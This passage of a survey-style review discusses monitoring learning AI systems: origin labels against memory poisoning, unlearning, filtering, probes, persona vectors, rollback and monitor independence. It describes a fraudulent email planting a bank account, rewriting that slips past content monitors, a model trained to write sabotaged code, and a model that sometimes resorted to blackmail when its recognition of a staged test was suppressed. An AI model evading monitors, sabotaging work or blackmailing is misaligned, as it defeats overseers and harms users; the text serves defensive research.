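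Derived items inherit the lowest label among their sources. With the order untrusted < agent < trusted, an item y that the agent derives from x₁, …, xₙ gets:

label(y) = min(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

The assistant's summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted, however neutral it sounds. If the assistant passes the email to a trusted program, the monitor also labels the program's output untrusted, because it can't track what happens inside the program.

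Before a consequential action, the monitor goes through these steps:

1. Take the value that matters for security, such as the account number.
2. Find the untrusted items in the retrieved memory that support this value. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the value. If there are at least two, allow the action.
4. If the user has just approved this exact action, allow it and cancel the approval so that nobody can use it again.
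5. Otherwise, refuse.

For the payment to Harlow Plumbing, the value is the account ending in 4471 and the untrusted item is the note from the email. If the supplier register and the bank both confirm the account, the payment goes through. Otherwise, the assistant asks the user. Ten more emails giving the same number would make no difference, because untrusted items don't count as confirmation.

Louck's case against judging content applies to any monitor whose verdict V(c) depends only on an item's content c. The true note and the false note about Harlow have the same content, so the monitor gives both the same verdict and is wrong about one of them. Some harmful items contain telling words, but a verdict based on those words depends on the wording staying the same. If the monitor flags c but passes c′, and c′ has the same effect on the agent, then rewriting c as c′ turns a refusal into an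 approval. Agents routinely rewrite their notes when they summarize, so this could happen unintentionally.

Louck calls a defence "malleable" if such a change can raise an item's authority without the consent of the user or a trusted source. He examined malleability in a small formal model of an agent's memory, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. A program enumerated every state that the model can reach. The model is secure if no untrusted item ever authorizes a consequential action without two independent confirmations or the user's fresh approval. Louck states three theorems about it:

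- T1: If the monitor decides from content, or from a record of derivation that itself depends on content, the defence is malleable and the model can reach an insecure state.
- T2: If the monitor doesn't fix labels of origin at writing, the model can reach an insecure state.
- T3: If the monitor fixes the labels and raises an item's authority only after confirmation or approval, the defence is not malleable and all 3,270 reachable states are secure.

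Louck also argues that T3 holds for any number of items and sessions. The program checked one step of that argument within the small model, and he generalized from there by hand.

T3 is less surprising than it may sound, because the condition the monitor checks before an action also defines security in the model. The theorem proves that the check can't be bypassed, but not that an action which passes it is harmless. T1 seems more important for monitors in general, though it concerns what rewriting can do, not how often it succeeds.

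Louck then compared five arrangements on eight language models from six companies, in simulated tasks such as payments and purchases. The figures are the percentages of attacks that led to the attacker's action:

| Defence | Direct attacks | Attacks that disguised their origin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Scoring content | 0 | 68 |
| Tracing derivation | 0 | 47 |
| Tracking data within one session, assuming a clean memory | 84 | 68 |
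| Authority fixed by origin | 0 | 0 |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. Scoring content stopped all the direct attacks, so it is useful as a first filter, but it was no better than no defence against disguised attacks. Louck also varied the threshold of a content judge on three models. The lowest threshold he tried that allowed every legitimate action also allowed 25.9 per cent of the disguised attacks, and the only one that stopped all the disguised attacks also stopped every legitimate action.

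In a test on Mem0, a memory system in commercial use that rewrites notes as it stores them, attacks succeeded in half of the episodes without the defence and in none of the 96 episodes with it. Another experiment removed parts of the defence one at a time. Removing the origin labels made attacks succeed as often as with no defence. Attacks still failed without the confirmation option, but the agent completed 77 per cent of its legitimate tasks instead of 96 per cent.

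Louck designed both the benchmark and its versions of the rival defences, though he gave the rivals favourable assumptions, such as perfect records of derivation. The zeros also partly result from the design, since a fixed rule refuses whatever lacks confirmation. They are good evidence that the rule works as intended in these tasks, but weaker evidence of how it would work in an ordinary office.

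The guarantees assume that the labels of origin are correct. If somebody takes over the accounting software, the monitor will still label its output as trusted. Requiring two confirmations limits the damage if the two sources don't depend on the same compromised system. The monitor must also work out which stored items led to a value. Louck leaves open what happens when an agent assembles a value from several fragments in its own reasoning. He doesn't try to prevent untrusted items from biasing answers, and the bias remained high with every defence he tested.

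Louck's rule leaves a larger gap for a monitor of harmful knowledge, because an item from a trusted source can still be harmful. A robot's owner, for example, is a trusted source but may teach it something dangerous. The coding agent that became more willing to write malicious software had learned from its own notes on ordinary programming, and the request for malicious software came from its user. Louck's rule would not block anything in that case, because neither the notes nor the user is an untrusted source.

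### Deleting a note and what came of it

Suppose the monitor detects a month later that the account number was false. By then the assistant has put it into a summary of supplier details, saved a payment template and sent a copy of the summary to a colleague's assistant. Deleting the note leaves all of these in place. Lin and colleagues list places where traces of a single item can survive, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, general lessons and shared stores. They cite an experiment with agents that learn new skills from old ones, in which removing the harmful skills restored little of the lost performance. Also removing everything derived from those skills restored more, but not all of it.

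To find what was derived from an item, the monitor needs a record of provenance. Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. Each statement has one or more justifications, and each justification lists other statements that the program must or must not believe for it to hold. A statement is "in" if at least one of its justifications holds and "out" if none does. When a statement goes out, the system rechecks every statement that depended on it.

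In the office, the payment template's only justification is the note from the email, so when the note goes out, the template does too. If the supplier summary also states that Harlow repairs boilers, and an invoice supports this, that statement stays in. A statement can also come back in. If the assistant used the rule "pay the old account unless there is a newer one", the old account is in again once the note is out. Doyle's system doesn't accept circular support, so two statements that rest only on each other both go out. The program keeps "out" statements in memory because it may need them again, so a monitor meant to remove dangerous content has to erase that content as well as mark it "out".

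Nakos and Forbus (2025), in *Towards knowledge autonomy in the Companion cognitive architecture*, describe the knowledge base of Companion, a research system at Northwestern University that reasons with more than 700,000 facts. Stored facts used to carry no record of where they came from. Every fact now has a provenance event, such as loading a file, reading a web page or talking to a user. When the system retracts an event, it forgets the facts that only that event supported.

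Nakos and Forbus give an example with two files. File A contains three facts, one of which is also in File B. Somebody edits File A, deleting the shared fact and one other, keeping the third and adding a new one. When the system loads the new version, it retracts the old one. The kept fact stays, and so does the shared fact, because File B still supports it. Only the other deleted fact, which has no remaining support, disappears. Before the system worked this way, forgetting the old File A would also have removed the shared fact.

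Events can form chains, such as "File A says that User B said X", and the system reconsiders X if it retracts any link. Each session is also an event, so an operator can withdraw everything the system stored in one session without touching the rest. Companion also sorts its facts into separate contexts, and Nakos and Forbus suggest holding new knowledge in one of them until somebody has vetted it. Vetting is needed because only 71.4 per cent of the 976 facts a Companion learned by reading a simple encyclopedia were correct. Nakos and Forbus built these features for maintenance and for judging sources, not for a separate monitor. The system doesn't yet record deletions, so a monitor could not look up what somebody had removed.

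Derivation is harder to record in an agent built on a language model. When the model writes a summary with fifty notes in its input, nobody can say for certain which of them influenced it. Lin and colleagues describe a cautious solution, LinEra, which counts everything the model could see as a source. Deleting a source then makes everything derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, the researchers deleted 1 per cent of the turns. When the model had summarized whole sessions, this erased 73.0 per cent of the derived memories, and the agent's question-answering score fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the model had summarized four turns at a time, it erased 3.8 per cent, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An agent is therefore much easier to correct when each of its notes draws on only a few sources.

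Rolling back the entire store to an old copy avoids having to trace which items were derived from which, but the agent loses everything it has learned since that copy was saved. The copy may also contain items that somebody has since deleted. Lin and colleagues therefore require a rollback to apply all later deletions and restrictions to the copy it restores. A rollback does not reverse payments that have already gone out, so those need a separate remedy.

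These methods work best for false information. Harmful information may be true and well supported, but that is no reason to keep it. The agent may also be able to work it out again after it is deleted. If a monitor deletes a note about when a burglar could enter the house but leaves the notes about the key and the holiday, the agent can infer the deleted note from those and write it again.

### Why keep knowledge outside the weights

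The methods described so far need separate items that a monitor can open, label and delete, which is one argument against training new knowledge into a network's weights. According to *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, an operator can delete a stored object and trace an output to the objects that contributed to it, whereas deleting knowledge from weights requires approximate methods that may leave some of it behind, and tracing an output to its sources requires estimates. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, adds that it is difficult to find out why a model behaved as it did when the relevant knowledge is spread over billions of parameters.

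*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers recovered supposedly deleted facts by examining a model's internal states or rephrasing a question. Deleting a text file can also fail if copies exist, but a monitor can search for them.

Miteski gives a different reason. If a user's accumulated knowledge stays in a separate store, the user can switch to a better model when the developer releases one and get its corrections without extra work. Training the knowledge into the weights would tie it to one model.

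Keeping knowledge in a model's weights also has advantages. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents*, weights allow fast responses without a search, take up little space and generalize well across tasks. A developer who keeps knowledge in separate records instead, so that a monitor can read it, loses performance, and competitors may not make the same choice.

Keeping knowledge outside the weights also doesn't guarantee that anyone can read it. Lin and colleagues describe one system that keeps the model's weights fixed but stores its memories in a matrix of numbers. They also describe systems that save a model's internal state to avoid processing the same text again. In one experiment, a model that reused a saved state made different decisions from one that processed the same visible text afresh, because the saved state carried information from the setting where it was made. A monitor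 reading only the text would have missed the difference.

An external store also does not change what the model learned before release. The owner of a cleaning robot can delete its note about bleach and ammonia, but the language model that runs the robot almost certainly learned the same fact in training.

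## Screening knowledge held in a network's weights

The language model that runs the cleaning robot can describe what happens when bleach meets ammonia, but it contains no entry about bleach that a monitor could open. A very small network shows why. Suppose it has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and turns two input numbers, x₁ and x₂, into an answer:

answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A network with two weights, which computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has learned two facts: the answer to the input (1, 1) is 4, and the answer to (1, −1) is 2. The only weights that give both answers are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1. Neither weight holds either fact, because each answer depends on both weights. If a monitor deletes w₂ by setting it to zero, the network outputs 3 for both inputs and has lost both facts. To keep the first fact but erase the second, so that its answer becomes 0, the monitor must change both weights to 2. The monitor can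 work this out only if it already knows which input to ask about.

A language model has billions of weights, and a training step can adjust all of them a little:

new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Training on a lesson adjusts each weight by a small step, in proportion to how the model's error on the lesson changes with that weight. A monitor that compares the weights before and after the lesson can measure how much they changed, but the differences don't show what the lesson was about. The monitor therefore has to control what the network learns from, observe the network while it runs, or test and change it afterwards.

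### Filtering the training data

A lesson is easiest to read while it is still text, before the network is trained on it. Screening it at that point is like screening a note when an agent writes it, except that the monitor can't later delete a lesson it wrongly let through.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well filtering works by training language models from scratch. They wanted the models to be ignorant of biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. As a stand-in they used related but less dangerous knowledge, such as facts about laboratory methods in virology. Their filter had two stages:

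1. A program searched every training document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms. About 92 per cent of documents passed at this stage.
2. A small classifier read the rest and estimated the probability that each was about the subject. The software removed documents above a threshold.

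The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged. This removed 9.36 per cent of the documents for the last phase of training instead of 4.96 per cent, so the classifier had been releasing nearly half of what the blocklist caught.

A second stage reduces false alarms because both stages must flag a document before the filter removes it, but it also adds misses. If the blocklist misses a share m₁ of the harmful documents and the classifier misses a share m₂ of those that reach it:

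total miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁)m₂

If the first stage misses 5 per cent and the second misses 10 per cent of what reaches it, the filter misses 14.5 per cent overall. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much instead of too little.

The models had 6.9 billion parameters (roughly, weights) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). On a test in which the models could not compare the possible answers with one another, the filtered models did no better than chance on the unwanted biology. Their general knowledge showed no measurable decline. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing subject, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about it, more than ten times as much as models treated only after training could resist. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not a large amount in absolute terms,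 since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They suspect that an attacker would find it harder to collect good training text.

In another experiment, more relevant to a system that keeps learning, the researchers trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. For comparison, the researchers also tested models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a network's internal processing of harmful text. These models quickly recovered the suppressed knowledge, although the articles were unrelated to it. A monitor that suppresses knowledge in a learning system's weights therefore has to check again after further training, even if nobody is attacking the system.

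Filtering does not stop a model from using the knowledge when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood a combination of retraining and supplied text. If an agent has a separate memory, keeping the knowledge out of its weights is therefore useful only if the monitor also screens the memory. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer could use this by leaving dual-use knowledge out of the weights and letting only trusted users consult it in a database. The monitor would then have separate records to restrict.

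Filtering training data seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, their models were not consistently harder to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise facts come from a few documents, while a tendency requires no precise knowledge. A filter would also have removed nothing from the programming notes that made the coding agent more willing to write malicious software, and it can miss traits passed on through harmless-looking data.

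A filter used before release also covers only the data the developer trained on. A household robot that updates its weights every night from the day's conversations would need filtering every night, and the filter would have to screen household conversations instead of scientific papers. The experiments don't show how well that would work.

### Reading activations

While a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next unless the network is learning, but the activations change with every input. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind is linear:

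p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of the probe's own weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the target content is present. To build a probe for burglary planning, someone collects conversations in which people plan break-ins and similar ones in which they don't, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. The monitor then flags any input for which p exceeds a threshold. Each check takes about as many multiplications as there are numbers in h, usually a few thousand, so the monitor can run at every word.

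A probe detects only knowledge that is active. The robot may know about toxic gases, but a probe for that knowledge will probably find nothing while the robot is folding towels. The monitor can ask questions to bring stored knowledge into the activations, but this covers only the subjects it asks about and can miss knowledge even there. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, note that probes could not find certain knowledge in models treated to forget it, although suitably written prompts still extracted it. Probes are therefore better at screening knowledge as a network learns or uses it than at listing what the network knows.

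For tendencies there is a related tool, the persona vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the method, which comes from Chen and colleagues. It begins with a description of a trait in ordinary words, such as "eager to please customers at the company's expense". The software collects the model's activations for replies that show the trait and for replies that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

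v = (mean of h with the trait) − (mean of h without it)

To score a new reply, the monitor projects its activations onto this vector:

s = (h·v)/|v|

Suppose there are only two activations, and the averages are (5, 1) with the trait and (2, 1) without it. Then v = (3, 0), and the two averages score 5 and 2. A new reply with activations (4, 7) scores 4, which is two-thirds of the way from the average without the trait to the average with it.

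A customer service agent that trains on its own conversations could answer the same fifty requests before and after each night's training. If its average score for eagerness to please rises, the monitor can detect the change before any reply is plainly wrong. The monitor can also score the next night's training data in advance. It runs the model over each conversation, compares the score with the score for the reply the model would have written itself, and flags conversations that score much higher, since training on them would probably strengthen the trait. Subtracting a multiple of v from the activations while the model runs weakens the trait without retraining.

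A monitor of a learning system needs the vector to stay valid while the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. The study extracted vectors for four traits at many points in the training of an open model, OLMo-3-7B. Vectors from early in training still steered the finished model, even after all the later stages meant to improve its behaviour. But the study tested steering, and a vector that can push a model towards a trait may still be a poor measure of small changes. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which used persona vectors to audit two models, leaves open whether its results would hold after further training.

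The same audit found that the standard procedure can't extract some vectors. This is a particular problem for harmful traits, because a model that refuses to display a trait produces no examples of it. The researchers instead took the vector from a related, differently trained version of the model. Failure to extract a vector for a trait is therefore no evidence that the model lacks the trait.

### Finding knowledge and removing it

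After a network has learned, the monitor can question it to find out what it knows. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this purpose, with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote the questions at a cost of over $200,000. They avoided truly dangerous information and asked about knowledge close to it or leading up to it. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a plan. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a version with about 3,700 questions.

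A monitor could give the network such a test after each update and look for a jump in the score, but the score can overstate what the network knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing at random among four options. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone.

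If the network knows something it shouldn't, the monitor can try unlearning. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, give the general form of most methods. Starting from the weights θ, the software looks for new weights θ′ that make this sum small:

J(θ′) = λ₁ × L_forget(θ′) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ′) + γ × distance(θ′, θ)

The first term is low when the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge, the second is low when it still does well on everything it should keep, and the third is low when the weights have changed little. The constants λ₁, λ₂ and γ set the relative weight of the terms. In the small network from the start of this section, L_forget could be the square of the output for (1, −1), and L_retain could be the squared difference between 4 and the output for (1, 1). If γ is zero, both remaining terms are zero when the weights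 are 2 and 2.

The simplest way to make a model forget unwanted text is to train it to increase its error on that text. Li and colleagues developed a different method, which pushes the model's activations for hazardous text in a chosen direction and keeps its activations for harmless text close to their original values. This greatly lowered models' WMDP scores and preserved most of their general ability. They reported that neither probes nor adversarial prompts recovered the knowledge.

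Deeb and Roger asked whether such methods remove knowledge or only hide it, and they define removal precisely. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. Then U has removed the fact if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In words, the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance, if the answer had been different. The small network passes this test, because its weights end up at 2 and 2 whatever the second answer used to be. If a monitor left the weights at 3 and 1 and added a program that blocks the question, the network would fail the test, although a user would see no difference.

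Nobody can calculate I for a language model, so Deeb and Roger used retraining to estimate it. They applied unlearning to sets of facts that reveal nothing about one another, then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628) and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning the date of one event doesn't teach a model the date of another, so if the model recovers facts it wasn't retrained on, they were still in its weights after unlearning.

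Deeb and Roger tested three kinds of unlearning on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, including a later form of Li and colleagues' method. They counted only treatments that lowered performance on other subjects by at most 5 per cent. After retraining, accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining was at least 88 per cent of what the original model reached after the same retraining, so these methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

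Deeb and Roger found an exception that may matter for learning systems. Unlearning seemed more robust when they applied it to the birthdays of invented people, which they had taught the model in an extra round of training. They took this as a warning that tests on recently taught facts can make unlearning look better than it is. But what a system learns after its release is also recent and added on top, so a monitor may have a better chance of removing this later knowledge than something from the original training. A few hundred birthdays taught at once are weak evidence for that, since a real system learns gradually and connects new facts with old ones.

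By 2026 researchers had many more methods, but the problem remained. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen methods, divides them into two families. Methods that change the weights rest on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are sufficient evidence of what it still knows, and they can damage its general ability. Methods that leave the weights alone and intervene while the model runs preserve its ability but may only suppress the output. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) notes that most methods need a list of what to forget and perform poorly on harmful requests worded differently from those on the list. It proposes listing only what the model should keep and making it forget everything else. This could suit a machine with one fixed job, but not a learning system.

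Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, conclude that tests of a model alone are not enough to show that a whole system has lost a piece of knowledge, because it can survive in memories and caches or return with later updates. They propose that an operator may claim success only if three conditions hold:

- remaining influence ≤ ε
- usefulness for other tasks ≥ η
- unintended changes ≤ κ

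The operator must set the limits ε, η and κ in advance. The first condition must hold for every path by which the knowledge could reappear and every kind of attack tested, and all three conditions must hold each time the system is tested. With three paths, four kinds of attack and monthly tests for a year, one deletion requires 144 measurements of remaining influence. This standard is demanding, but repeated tests are more important for a learning system than for most other systems, because O'Brien and colleagues saw ordinary training undo a suppression.

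### Restricting use and leaving the knowledge in place

Removing knowledge may not even be desirable. Li and colleagues warn that making a network forget computer security could harm defenders as much as attackers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety plans, notes that removing a capability may eliminate too many beneficial uses and has so far been technically difficult. A monitor can instead leave the network's knowledge in place and change how readily the network uses it.

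*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes a way to screen knowledge held in a network's weights. An adapter is a small set of additional numbers that changes a network's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. A common type adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together may contain only about 33,000.

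Lowet and Kurzeja had a language model write about 18,000 documents based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its model Claude should behave. The documents showed AI systems giving good advice in difficult situations or acting well in stories. A second collection, similar in form, was based on a handbook about careful work that contained nothing about values. The researchers trained one adapter on each collection and subtracted the second from the first, to cancel whatever the two had in common, such as style. The model then runs with the weights

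W + αΔW

where ΔW is the difference between the adapters and α is a strength that the operator can change at any time.

In tests on a small model, the adapters raised the failure rate of attacks that worked towards a harmful request over several turns of conversation by about 30 percentage points. Neither adapter was trained on harmful requests. At the same adapter strength, the share of harmless requests that the model refused rose by 10 to 18 percentage points. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but the model got worse at programming and using software tools.

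These adapters restrict the use of knowledge but do not remove it. When α is zero, the expression above is just W, so the original model and its knowledge are intact. The adapters are therefore a poor defence if someone steals the weights, but an operator who controls the running system can make use of a reversible restriction. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising α for a conversation that looks suspicious. The cleaning robot could then answer ordinary questions about bleach and become more cautious when a monitor flags the conversation. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters.

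### Going back to an earlier version

If the monitor restores a copy of the weights saved before a lesson, it can be sure that the lesson is no longer in them. A model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a year of nightly copies would need only about 5 terabytes. The greater drawback is that the model also loses everything it learned after the copy was saved, as happens when separate records are rolled back.

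The operator can recover most of this by repeating the training. Suppose a robot has had 100 lessons and the monitor finds that lesson 40 was harmful. The operator restores the copy from before lesson 40 and retrains the robot on lessons 41 to 100. Xu and colleagues also use retraining without the unwanted data as the standard for defining exact unlearning.

The amount of computation this screening takes depends on how much the system learns. O'Brien and colleagues report that their retraining attacks on about 300 million tokens took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. A household that talked to its robot for 20,000 tokens a day would need about 40 years to produce that much text, so screening one robot takes little computation. A company that trained a single model on a million such households would collect about 65 times that much text every day, and its model would probably be larger.

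Besides the computing, the operator has to keep every past lesson, including private conversations, in a second store that somebody must protect. Later lessons may also carry the influence of the bad one. If the robot wrote some of its own training examples after lesson 40, repeating them teaches it part of lesson 40 again. The monitor also has to determine how far to go back. The agent that learned to hand out refunds changed suddenly, between two of its tests, and a similar jump in a network would show which copy to go back to. The models that trained on tasks they had generated themselves became less safe gradually, so there is no obvious date to return to.

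Storing each month's lessons in a separate adapter would make them easier to undo. The monitor could switch off March's adapter and keep the rest, much as it would delete a record. But April's adapter was trained with March's in place and may not work properly without it.

None of this helps once copies of the weights are outside the operator's control. The International AI Safety Report, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, notes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a downloaded model.

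### Knowing everything the system knows

Probes, examinations and filters all look for kinds of knowledge that somebody chose beforehand. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a more ambitious aim, which they call informed oversight. They are concerned with misalignment, by which they mean an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. To rule it out for a given output, it would be enough for the overseer to

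- know everything the system knew when it produced the output, and
- always judge correctly whether to endorse the output.

"Know" here covers anything that somebody could in principle predict from the system or its training, even if the system can't put it into words. If a loan program gives minority applicants lower scores and a probe could find this in its activations, the program "knows" about it in this sense, much as a person can have an unconscious bias.

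Like other checks at the time of use, informed oversight has the advantage that the overseer judges one particular output. Shah and colleagues give the example of an overseer who asks a system what side effects a plan has, when those side effects are harmful. If the system answers falsely, an informed overseer would also know that it had decided to hide them.

Screening would still miss some harms. An AI system might design a chemical compound with destructive properties that no one, including the system, foresaw. Shah and colleagues class such cases as mistakes, which need other safeguards, such as checking each action before the system carries it out. The burglar who has watched the family load the car poses a similar problem, because the missing information is outside the system. Shah and colleagues consider informed oversight tractable in principle but don't know whether it will work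 in practice.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic brought this aim somewhat closer with *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, turns activations into a list of words, and nobody has to choose a subject beforehand. It measures how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current word and all later ones. Averaging this effect over positions in the text and over a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer:

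J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final/∂h_ℓ

To read a particular set of activations, the software multiplies them by this matrix and applies the model's usual last step, which turns final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary:

scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W_U is the model's table for converting activations into words, and softmax turns the results into scores that add up to one. The activations make the model more likely to produce the highest-scoring words, now or later.

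Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a model completing the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The list contains "spider", which appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern to work out its answer.

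The most relevant result for a monitor comes from a model that researchers trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary programming requests, the list at the start of its reply included "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud", even when the code looked unremarkable. The list for an unmodified model contained no such words. The harmful tendency in the weights was therefore readable before it had done any damage. But the researchers knew what they had planted, and a monitor that found "fake" in the list of an unfamiliar model would have to work out what it referred to. In another case, the same word meant that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized a test scenario as staged. The model had never resorted to blackmail in that scenario, but it sometimes did after the researchers suppressed the patterns for "fake", "fictional" and similar words. A monitor that tests a learning system with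 invented requests could likewise be misled if the system recognizes the test.

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. According to Anthropic, the patterns it reads cover a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity. When the researchers removed these patterns, the model could hardly solve multi-step problems, but it still produced fluent text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Recalling simple facts doesn't seem to depend on these patterns.

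The lens might show "burglary" while the household assistant combines the notes about the key and the holiday, because that takes several steps of reasoning. If a caller asks where the key is and the answer is stored in the model's weights, the model could reply without any revealing word appearing in the lens's list.

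## How independent the monitor is

Researchers calculate the Jacobian lens from the network it reads, and they train a probe on that network's activations. Both can run as separate programs on separate computers, but neither can tell a dangerous lesson from a harmless one if the network represents them in the same way. The monitor will then fail on the same lessons as the network. Other kinds of separation may help more than running the monitor as a separate program.

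### Five kinds of separation

Take the office assistant that stored a fraudster's note about Harlow Plumbing's new bank account. Its monitor could be separate from it in five ways:

- It runs as a separate process, so the assistant can't overwrite it or crash it.
- It has separate training data, so it may lack the gaps and falsehoods in the assistant's.
- It belongs to a different model family, meaning that it doesn't share a design or descend from the same trained network.
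- Somebody wrote its specification of harm, the definition of what it should flag, separately from the assistant's own rules.
- A separate organisation runs it, with no interest in overlooking the assistant's faults.

A monitor can have one of these and lack the others. Suppose the office hires an auditing firm, which runs a monitor on its own servers. The firm licenses the same language model that the assistant uses and copies the office's policy, which defines a note as harmful if it contains an instruction to send money. The note about Harlow contains only an account number, so the assistant and the monitor both pass it, for the same reason. The office's bookkeeper could have caught it with a short program that looks up every new account number in the supplier register.

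| Monitor | Separate process | Separate training data | Different model family | Separate specification | Separate organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing firm's copy of the assistant's model | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Another company's model, which the office runs under its own policy | yes | in part | yes | no | no |
| Bookkeeper's look-up program | yes | needs none | not a trained model | yes | no |

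The second monitor's training data are only partly separate, because AI companies train on much of the same public text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) discusses this problem for software that AI models write, defend and test. The engineering standard IEEE 1012 requires whoever verifies a system to be technically, managerially and financially independent of its developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three requirements and still license the same model. He therefore treats independence as something to measure for each pair of systems.

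Ghanem adds that systems can also share tools and inputs, or a method of checking, which the five separations leave out. If the assistant and the monitor consult the same corrupted supplier register, both will accept the wrong account. A rule that two sources must confirm a payment fails in the same way if both sources copy from one database. As for the method of checking, a program that applies fixed rules shares no training with a language model, but it can find only the faults that somebody wrote rules for. Ghanem's central claim is that AI systems of common origin fail together across all three roles, but he says nobody has yet measured this.

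### Constraints inside an agent and a therapist outside a robot

*S-Assess* (Wallace, 2005) describes a monitor with a separate specification but no separate process. Wallace assumes that an agent's knowledge is inadequate for its task, so he keeps the constraints on its behaviour apart from its knowledge base and allows the two to conflict. The constraints form a tree of goals, subgoals and actions that specifies which subgoals and actions may serve each goal, and in what order.

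The agent runs on Soar, the architecture underlying Rosie. It proposes and ranks possible actions. Before the agent chooses one, S-Assess adds each proposed action in turn to a record of what the agent has done so far and compares the result with the tree. S-Assess rejects any action that has no place in the tree or comes out of order. If it rejects them all, the agent can take no action, look for alternatives or ask a person.

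Wallace tested this on an agent that was supposed to get, prepare and eat food. Its knowledge let it perform six actions in any order, so it might preheat the oven repeatedly. He wrote six sets of constraints, and the agent followed them in all 50 runs with each set. The test was small, and although it shows that S-Assess enforces constraints, it doesn't show that anyone can write the right ones for a harder task.

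The 62 rules of S-Assess run inside the agent, and the constraints are stored in the agent's working memory. Wallace therefore requires that the agent never overwrite them, and leaves a read-only version for future work. This requirement is hard to guarantee in an agent that keeps learning, because one learning error could corrupt both its knowledge and the check on it.

He put the monitor inside the agent because an external monitor, as he describes it, sees only what the agent does or chooses to report. It may therefore detect an error too late, and the agent can withhold its plans. An internal monitor sees the agent's intentions before the agent acts. Giving a separate monitor access to the knowledge store is an attempt to combine independence with an inside view, though the monitor would still not see every intention the agent forms from that knowledge.

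DREAM, a European research project on robots for the therapy of autistic children, planned a subsystem to watch the robot's decisions and stop any that could distress or harm a child. Its *D6.5 Self-monitoring sub-system* (2019) reported that the technology was not mature enough, and the team delivered a discussion paper instead of software. Such a monitor would have to recognize a child's emotions, infer what the child knows and wants, and predict the effects of the robot's actions. It would also need a subtle definition of harm. Some distress is part of exposure therapy for a phobia, so a monitor with a simple rule against causing distress would block the treatment.

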